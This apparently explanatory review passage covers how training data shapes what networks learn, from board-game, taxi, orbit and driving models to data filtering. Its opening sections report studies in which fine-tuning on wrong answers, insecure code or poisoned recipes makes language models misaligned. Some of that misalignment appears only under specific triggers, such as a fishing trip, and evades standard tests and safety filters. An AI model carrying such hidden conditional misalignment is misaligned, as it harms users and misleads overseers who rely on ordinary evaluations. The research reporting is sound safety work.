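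Training on harmless errors can cause misalignment, as training on dangerous advice does. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked models for wrong answers to school mathematics problems, had them make the answers progressively worse, and sorted the results into five levels of severity. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mild error gave 110 and a severe one gave 240 after nonsensical working. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports rules produced the same trend.

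After this training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment, the researchers taught models one false fact at a time and used a probe to measure how far the true version outranked the false one internally. Models with a larger gap were more misaligned, with one clear exception among the twelve facts. Describing a whole world in which the false fact was true caused less misalignment than simply asserting it for 11 of the 12, and also left a weaker trace of the truth. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, since nothing in them looks harmful.

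This suggests that the same errors can be random for one system and systematic for another, which would connect these results with the image experiments. A network that starts from random weights can find no pattern in a set of arbitrary wrong answers, so it can only memorise them. For a language model, which already encodes many of the right answers, the wrong answers share the property of being wrong, and text about liars and villains gives the model a ready-made way to produce more of them.

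However, Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones. This may be partly because their scoring excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and obvious errors produced more of those answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list rival explanations based on personas, on the intentions that the data imply and on the training process itself, and point out that researchers have tested them on different models and data.

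Low rates of misalignment are particularly hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports rates of about 5% after fine-tuning on harmless but odd data, such as a preference for scatological jokes and topics. Some published rates for insecure code are no higher. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that training on the same requests with good answers had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the larger effects. They also found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. One may be more deceptive, for example, and the other more abusive.

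The share of wrong data at which misalignment appears also depends on how researchers test for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked it to write its answers as Python text, which resembles the training code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared even with 5%.

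Later training on good examples also hid some of the effect. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code looked normal on the standard questions. In the Python format, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that format. The correction mostly worked, but it would have looked complete if the model had been tested only on the standard questions.

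Dubiński and colleagues also ran a close equivalent of the scooter-rider example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness was unchanged. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The team knew to ask about fishing because they had written the recipes, whereas a developer who didn't know which examples had bad answers would have had no reason to ask about it.

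## Experiments with the amount, mix and relevance of data

The choice of training examples affects what a network represents even when every label is correct. Researchers study this by training similar networks on different data and examining what each one encodes. Board games, street maps and simulated orbits suit these experiments because researchers know the true state at every step and can check a probe's output against it.

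### How often a fact has to appear

For language models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the scaling law

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (words and pieces of words). Halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. L is an average over all kinds of text, so the formula doesn't show how much text a model needs before it learns a particular fact.

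*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measured how the frequency of individual concepts in the training data affects accuracy in models that learn from captioned web pictures. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another ten. Average accuracy was lowest for concepts that never appeared. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, later found that a model recognised common objects less accurately when they appeared beside something they rarely accompany in the training data.

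Those two studies measured answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined the internal activity behind them. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", an intermediate layer holds some activity s for Miles Davis, and the last layer holds the activity o that produces "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. The relation between musicians and instruments has a linear representation if a single matrix W and offset b can replace those steps for nearly every musician:

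o ≈ Ws + b.

The researchers calculated W and b from eight examples per relation. They used them to edit the activity for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and counted how often such edits worked. They treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect linearity. To measure frequency, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared in the same sequence.

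Edits passed the 90% mark in relations whose pairs appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B (7 billion weights), 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B (1 billion), so the smallest model needed the most repetition. The timing of the repetitions made little difference in the OLMo models, for which the team had copies saved during training. A relation that was common enough early in training already had a linear representation by then.

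A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the edits worked only 44% of the time and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The thresholds come from correlations across 24 relations and three models. Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequency of a fact on its own, so common relations may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency. The order of magnitude is informative, but the exact figures probably don't apply to other kinds of systems.

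### Expert games and random games

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on about 112,000 games by human players, mostly from championships, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

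The championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-game version's 0.01%, each on new games of the kind it had trained on. Memorised games can't explain the second figure, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with one particular move out of the four possible.

A probe with one hidden layer predicted the contents of each square from the random-game version's activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with 9.4% for the championship version and about 25% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other colour. The network's predicted moves then shifted towards those legal on the altered board.

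The random games covered many more board positions than the championship games, but there were almost 180 times as many of them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on smaller samples, which helps separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. With 20,000 games, models that started from random weights made illegal moves 5–18% of the time on championship games and 24–38% on random games. With 200,000 random games, the error rate was still 14–21%. Much of the original version's accuracy on random games therefore came from the number of games.

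Each model was tested only on its own kind of game, so these error rates don't show which kind is better for learning the rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the two original Othello networks and replaced 10% of their moves with random legal ones. The network trained on championship games then completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the one trained on random games completed 97%. Championship players avoid bad positions, so the championship network had little training on which moves are legal in them.

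### The street map behind a taxi route

Vafa and colleagues ran their main experiment on Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (computed after randomly changing the street lengths), and random walks. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move.

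All three networks almost always produced a legal next turn. This is a weak test, because many intersections allow the same turns, so a network that does not distinguish two intersections can still produce a legal turn. The researchers therefore devised two tests of the map implied by a network's turns.

The first test takes two routes to the same intersection on trips with the same destination, so the same turns are possible after either route. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route, and the pair passes only if the network gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route as well. The second test takes two different positions and finds short sequences of turns that are possible from one but not the other. It measures how many of these sequences the network accepts only from the position where they are possible.

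The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. These are the results:

| Training routes | Training tokens | Same-place test | Different-places test | Valid routes with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 5% | 24% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 50% | 100% | 97% |

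The training data differ in both amount and kind, as they did in Othello, but the network trained on noisy shortest paths provides a partial control. It had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network and about 17 times as many weights, yet it scored hardly any better. The random-walk network had the same design as the noisy one and only 2.8 times as much data, so its much better scores are more likely due to the kind of route than to the amount of data.

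To draw the implied maps, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 routes and traced them on the real intersections. Where a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their software added the invented street that let it follow the rest of the route for longest. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the street map.

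Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and disagree about the random-walk network. They could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the network's activity to move the encoded position next to the destination, and checked whether the next turn was right for the new position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it was right more than half the time. A probe could also predict with 89% accuracy which intersection a given turn leads to. By the strict definition given at the start, which requires that the network use the information as well as that it be decodable, the network does represent the intersections.

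The network's errors arise because thousands of intersections share a few dimensions of its activity, so their codes overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This happens mainly on long routes when the destination is still far away. Situations with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map test. In Beckmann and colleagues' sample, 94 pairs of routes failed the same-place test, but even in these pairs the network's activity encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes.

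The random-walk network therefore has an accurate map but can't always track its position on it, again because the training data has poor coverage, in this case of long journeys. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test so that it required no longer-range planning than the training data did.

Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the original conclusion about the other two networks. They could reliably decode only 13% of intersections from the shortest-path network and 17% from the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues' probe had scored above 90% on both, but it used a different decoding method and averaged over examples, which gives busy intersections more weight. The two networks did encode the approximate direction of the destination, which is enough to continue a good route but not to recover from a detour. Shortest paths, like recordings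 of skilled drivers, contain few examples of getting back on course.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well using different quantities from the ones a physicist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had encoded these quantities in a usable form, a little further training should have taught it to predict the force.

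The researchers fine-tuned the model on a small share of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on more solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

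More data of the same kind might not have helped, because the input format was part of the problem. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated to it as distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a linear probe could recover a bin's position from the trained network only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). In a simpler experiment with waves, the error of this spatial map followed

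1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins thus required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors no longer threw off the predicted orbits. What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they received. With 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well (R² of about 0.9). With only the last two, it could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions continues a curve, as Kepler did, while the network given two encodes the force it would need to calculate the next step as Newton did.

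The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by test error would have favoured the one without Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the networks' activity to check whether the networks use the quantities they encode. They also simulated a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, which makes the force much easier to calculate than in the original study.

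The training task also limits how finely a network distinguishes situations. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to report the whole board. When the reported board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same answer in training, so training does little to make the network tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues saw similar grouping in the taxi network, but that network also had separate codes for individual intersections. The grouping even made confusing two intersections less harmful, because the mistaken intersection usually allowed the same turns.

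### Shortcuts, and useful features left unused

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied shortcuts, such as predicting a pedestrian from a zebra crossing. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A standard network correctly classified 97% of new images with the same mix, but only 60% of those showing waterbirds over land, where the background suggested the wrong answer.

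The network had learned what a waterbird looks like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept all the earlier layers of such a network unchanged and refitted only the last one, on a small set of images in which background no longer predicted the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%.

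Hospitals can create the same problem unintentionally. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, one with a far higher rate of pneumonia than the other. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by where they were X-rayed would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

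To isolate the cause, the team selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the first two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on new images from the first two. A tenfold difference made the shortcut more useful, which raised the network's score at the first two hospitals but not at the third.

Chess networks may also contain information they don't use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict chess moves and fitted probes to decode the board from the last layer. They played against each network, choosing legal moves that made the probe's output as wrong as possible. In a network trained on 16 million human games, about 81% of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the board the probe decoded. The last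 layer mostly contained the correct information, but the network made the illegal moves anyway. Training a network to output the board as well as the next move hardly reduced its errors.

This seems to conflict with the Othello edits, which did change the predicted moves. The results may differ because Li and colleagues edited several layers, starting at an earlier one, whereas Balogh and Jelasity's probe read only the last layer. By that layer, a network may already have used the board to choose its move, and the copy of the board that remains may have no further effect.

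### Fewer examples, better chosen

If error falls as a power law with the amount of data, most additional examples add little, and careful selection might do better than collecting more. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used a simple mathematical model of learning to derive a rule for which examples to keep. It is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful, since the easy ones mostly repeat each other, and the easy ones when data is scarce, because the learner first needs the general pattern.

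"Beyond neural scaling laws" reports that 20% of ImageNet's training images could be removed without losing accuracy. The method groups images by similarity, without using the labels, and discards those closest to the middle of a group, which count as easy. The scores tested for choosing images removed more from some classes than from others, so the experiments limited how unbalanced the classes could become. Keeping hard examples can also mean keeping mislabelled images, since these are often hard to fit.

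Text for language models contains far more that is worth removing. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of filtering the same huge collection of web pages. The best filter used a small classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble good explanations and answers to instructions, and kept only about the top tenth. A model with 7 billion weights trained on those pages scored 64% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This was 6.6 points more than the previous best model with public training data, and training used 40% less computation.

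Strict filters leave less text, so developers of large models may have to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the cost in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They fitted the amount of new text that would be worth as much as U tokens repeated R times after the first pass:

D′ = U + 15.4·U·(1 − e^(−R/15.4)).

Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text. Forty passes are equivalent to only about 15 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times as much. Repetition also can't add facts or situations that the original text lacks.

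*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) responds to this limit by filtering less strictly. It combines several classifiers, because each one ranks different pages highly, and uses a language model to rephrase some of the text. In a one-trillion-token training run, the full dataset gave about the same MMLU score as the DataComp-LM data, but it contained four times as much distinct original text. The best filter therefore depends on how long the model will train, because only a long run uses up the best tenth of the data and has to repeat it many times.

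### Does filtering remove the rare cases?

Researchers disagree about whether strict filters also remove rare material that a system needs. The main evidence for filtering is that test scores rise even though the filters discard most of the text. Filtering can also make useful facts more frequent in the training data if it removes advertising and duplicates and the developer replaces them with other good pages.

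*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that removing a topic from training data need not harm a model's other abilities. The researchers filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked much of this knowledge, and it was hard to restore with further training, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The result also supports the case against filtering, because if a filter accidentally removed a rare but useful subject, the model's general scores could stay the same and the loss would be just as hard to notice.

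Some filters remove certain groups' text by accident. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a word list meant to exclude offensive pages from a widely used dataset. The list removed about 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English.

Toxic text can also help a model to represent what developers want it to avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models with different shares of text from the forum 4chan. Models trained on more of this text encoded toxicity in a way that was easier to separate from other features. They produced more toxic text at first, but after the researchers steered them away from the toxicity feature, they balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained only on clean text.

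The evidence for and against filtering concerns different outcomes. Benchmarks such as MMLU measure common school and university subjects, so a model can improve on them while getting worse on rare subjects. The frequency results suggest how this could happen. If a filter cuts the number of times a fact appears from 5,000 to 500, the fact falls below the range in which OLMo-7B reliably formed linear representations, although the model might still recall it. Feldman's argument about memorising single examples also suggests that filtering could harm performance on rare cases. Good evidence supports filtering out duplicates and junk, but a developer who cares about rare cases has to count them before and after filtering, and test the model on them separately.

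### High scores on familiar data

Several of these networks had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but encoded very different things. The taxi networks all chose legal turns, and the bird network looked almost perfect when the backgrounds matched. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured how much testing on such data can miss. They trained four types of network on 10 million human chess games to report the complete position after every move, and counted an answer as correct only if every detail was right.

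Medium-sized networks of all four types, with about 17 to 21 million weights, were right on 99.85–99.94% of positions from new human games and 92.5–98.1% of positions from random legal games of the same lengths. The rules were identical, so a network that had learned only the rules would have done equally well on both. The gap was smaller for larger networks but did not disappear.

Balogh and Jelasity found a similar gap using an opponent that chose its moves to provoke illegal replies. Their network trained on 16 million human games almost always predicted legal moves in ordinary test games, but the opponent forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games with familiar openings and 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

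A network trained on 10 million random games still made an illegal move against the same opponent in 97% of games, even from openings in its own training data. Broad coverage does not make up for too little data, and random chess games spread over so many positions that 10 million may be too few to learn the rules from, much as 200,000 were too few in Othello.

A single test on unfamiliar data isn't enough either. One of Walker and Lyons's largest networks came second of four on random games of ordinary length, with 98.7% of positions correct. On full-length random games, which are longer, it came last with 61.2%. To choose between networks, a developer needs tests that differ from the training data in the same ways that real use will.

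## Experiments with driving models: what they learn about other road users

Driving models are harder to study than board-game models because nobody has a complete record of what happened on the street, including what each driver intended. Researchers can still train driving models on different amounts and mixes of data, then compare their predictions, internal activity and driving in simulation.

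### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They cut the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples, each with 5 seconds of history and 11 seconds of future. The networks received the road layout, the traffic lights and the position, speed, heading and size of each road user, but no camera images. They predicted the movements of eight road users together by giving a probability to each of a fixed set of small displacements at every step, which means a network of this kind can represent several possible futures instead of averaging them.

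The team trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on seven different computing budgets. They describe the loss with the same kind of formula as the one for language models in the previous section:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training examples and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. On a fixed budget, a larger network can process fewer examples, so each budget C has a best compromise. The best number of weights grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use about 4.3 times as many weights and 2.8 times as many examples.

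For the same amount of training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, and a network needs a lot of data to get enough examples of the less common manoeuvres. They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language does.

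The loss fell as computation grew, but the curve began to flatten. A power law plus a constant, L(C) = aC^b + L∞, fitted the results much better than a power law alone. The constant may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can know for certain which way another driver will turn. It may also come from the study itself, because the networks went through the same recordings several times, the examples overlapped heavily, and the inputs left out much of what a camera captures, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Recording more driving would help if repetition is the cause, but not if the networks lack information that only richer inputs would provide.

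Other vehicles were harder to predict than the ego vehicle, and the prediction loss for them fell more slowly as computation grew. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle records its own motion completely and without perception errors, whereas its sensors detect other vehicles imperfectly and sometimes miss them. A planner's accuracy on its own path may therefore be a poor guide to how well it anticipates the traffic around it.

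Recordings of other drivers can help train the ego vehicle. Networks trained without the ego vehicle's path as a target could still predict it reasonably well, and they improved with computation at a similar rate. Ten miles driven by other road users helped about as much as two to three miles driven by Waymo's own drivers. Footage from elsewhere may be less useful per mile, because all the observed vehicles were on the same roads as a Waymo car at the same time.

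The researchers tested driving by briefly fine-tuning the networks to follow a route and letting them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the simulated traffic replayed recordings and some reacted to the vehicle the network was driving. A run counted as a failure if the network caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training computation grew, again roughly as a power law plus a constant. The team caution that they tested too narrow a range of training computation to establish a law for driving performance.

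### What another thousand hours is worth

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA asked how much data a given improvement would require. They trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Each network received camera images, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and predicted a single path for the next three seconds.

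The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the end of the three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by less than 3%. They estimated that a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Their fitted curve is

error = 0.543 + 1.358·h^(−0.396),

where h is the number of hours and the error is scaled so that the largest measured value is 1. At 8,192 hours the second term is only about 0.04, so according to this curve no amount of driving could reduce the error by more than about 7%. Even this may be too hopeful. When the team fitted the curve to the smaller datasets only, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that in fact took 8,192.

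The limit depends on the network as well as the data. A version with about 70% more weights needed only around 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's best result. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data and improved the most, while lane changes made up 3% and improved more slowly. An average over all driving therefore mostly measures lane keeping.

### Adding rare scenarios instead of more of everything

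If adding ordinary driving data helps so little, a developer might do better to collect situations the network handles badly. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They sorted 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours of driving, into 23 types of scenario. In open-loop tests, the average distance from the recorded path fell in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of examples, so doubling the data reduced it by about 12%.

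They then picked two types on which the network did poorly and increased their share of a dataset of 2 million examples, keeping the total the same. These are the average errors on each type:

| Scenario type | Examples of this type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to leave for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
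| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

For the second type, 842 more examples reduced the error by 17%. According to the general curve, reducing the average error by 17% would take about 2.7 times as much data of every kind, or more than 3 million extra examples. The comparison is rough because errors on a rare type may not follow the average. The researchers also don't report whether the other 21 types got worse when their share of the data fell. But the difference is so large that targeted collection is very likely the better way to address a known weakness.

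It only works for known weaknesses, though, and a developer cannot list every rare situation. Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a network can sometimes handle situations missing from its training data. They removed two types of situation entirely, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training examples, the network did much worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on, but with 2 million the gap mostly closed. The training data still included fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles, and the network had apparently learned to combine them. A rare situation made of familiar parts may therefore need fewer examples of its own than one with an entirely new element.

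### What a network encodes about its neighbours

Prediction errors and collision rates don't show whether a network anticipates other vehicles or follows simple rules that usually work. Jeon and colleagues used the probe described at the start, which uses a network's activity to predict which cell of an 8 by 8 grid a neighbouring car will occupy. They applied it to three kinds of network. The first kind learned by behaviour cloning from between 100 and 80,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The second learned by reinforcement learning, driving in a simulator and receiving rewards for reaching its goal safely. The third, SMART, is a published network that predicts the movements of many vehicles.

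With more training data, the cloned network's rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18% with 100 scenes to 7% with 10,000, but it was still 7% with 80,000. The probe's advantage over an identical probe on the raw input followed a similar pattern for positions one second ahead, growing from 2 percentage points with 100 scenes to 7 with 10,000, then slipping to 6 with 80,000. For positions four seconds ahead, the advantage never exceeded 2.3 points.

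These points refer to the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it names a cell with how many of the true cases it finds. The researchers averaged it over all the cells, so cells that cars rarely enter count as much as common ones. The best score for neighbouring vehicles was below 10%, while the score for the ego vehicle's future position was above 50%. The cloned network's activity therefore contained a fairly clear plan for its own movements but only weak information about where other vehicles would go, at least in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

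The reinforcement-learning network had a collision rate of only 2.3% with other vehicles after training on 10,000 scenes. Yet the probe on its activity predicted positions four seconds ahead slightly less accurately than the probe on the raw input. Either a car can avoid most collisions in this simulator by reacting to what is close, or the network holds its longer-range predictions in a form that the probe cannot read.

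Jeon and colleagues also examined which neighbours the cloned network encoded best, by comparing the probabilities that the two probes gave to each neighbour's correct cell. With 100 training scenes, the network's advantage over the raw input hardly depended on how far away the neighbour would be a second later. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. But among nearby vehicles, the network encoded those moving away about as well as those approaching, so more data had not taught it to pick out the vehicles it might hit.

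The researchers then took simulated drives that ended in a collision and compared the probe's probabilities for each cell shortly before the crash with their averages over whole drives. If the network had anticipated the danger, the cells around the other vehicle should have stood out early. Four, three and two seconds before the collision, the signal in the cloned network was weak and spread out. It became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second (ten steps). A car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres in that time and needs about 24 metres to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but it had too few collisions to fill much of the grid.

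The analysis includes only drives that ended in a crash, so it leaves out any drive in which the network detected a dangerous vehicle three seconds ahead and avoided it. The late signal therefore helps describe the failures, but doesn't show how early the network usually detects danger. Part of the rise in the last second is also unavoidable, because a vehicle about to hit the car must be near it.

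Jeon and colleagues deleted a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes, which should make driving easier. When they deleted all of them, both the cloned and the reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. Nearly all the training scenes contain several vehicles, so empty roads were rare in training. Performance fell less for networks trained on more scenes.

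### Changing a prediction to see whether the plan changes

Jeon and colleagues ran the intervention described at the start to test whether the networks use what they encode about their neighbours. They changed a neighbour's encoded future position and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan responded. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the cloned network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART.

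Only a minority of these cases corrected a mistake. In most, the researchers moved the neighbour's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path and checked whether the plan avoided it:

| Network | Neighbour moved into the path | Wrong prediction corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The left-hand column is fairly good evidence that plans depend on what the networks encode about other vehicles, which the strict definition of a representation requires. The right-hand column is evidence about whether better predictions would lead to better plans, but its samples are small. A result of 8 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate between about 25% and 75%.

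The cloned network changed its route in 20 of 23 cases, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where the altered traffic left room to do so. A large enough change to a network's activity might disturb its plan whatever the change means, so a comparison with random positions is important. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples with random positions, in which the plan stayed the same or became erratic, but they give no overall count. They also read the plans from a probe and did not let the altered networks drive, so the experiment does not show how many collisions the corrections would have prevented.

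### Removing road users who don't matter

Deleting vehicles at random removes both relevant and irrelevant ones. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) separated the two by asking people to watch scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user who influenced the ego vehicle's driver. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if anyone marked it. This rule was deliberately cautious, and 24% of the relevant road users were marked by only one person. Even so, on average only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

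The researchers then deleted all the others and used three types of network to predict the ego vehicle's path. If the deleted road users really had no influence, the recorded path was still the right answer and the predictions should have stayed the same. Each network predicted six paths, and its error was the distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The deletions changed this error by 25–38%, depending on the network.

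That percentage counts changes in both directions, and the error shrank in about 43% of scenes. The average error of MultiPath++, the network with the 38% change, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. In one of those, the network no longer predicted the driver's right turn.

The networks distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Removing the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, and removing all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 metres, but the irrelevant group was much larger. When the researchers removed the same number of irrelevant road users as relevant ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres, about a third as much as for the relevant ones.

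Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining sensitivity. In some scenes, the predicted paths broke the rules of the road map once the other vehicles were removed, which suggests that the network had inferred the drivable area from those vehicles. A row of parked cars marks the edge of the road about as well as the map does, so the network can use it as a shortcut. This could also explain why the networks that Jeon and colleagues tested left the road more often when it was empty.

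More training data reduced both the prediction error and the sensitivity. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training also cut one network's average error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and its change after deletion from 25% to 22%. Deleting road users whom people had labelled irrelevant made less difference; for another network, the change fell from 38% to 37%.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, question the labels behind these results. Roelofs and colleagues told the annotators not to reason about chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, for example, annotators had to mark only the car directly in front of the ego vehicle, even though the ego vehicle would also have to stop if the car at the head of the queue braked. Road users who have no influence individually may also matter as a group. The recordings can't be used to check this because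 they show only what the driver did with everyone present. If a model's prediction changes when road users are removed, the new prediction could sometimes be right and the recorded path wrong for the altered scene.

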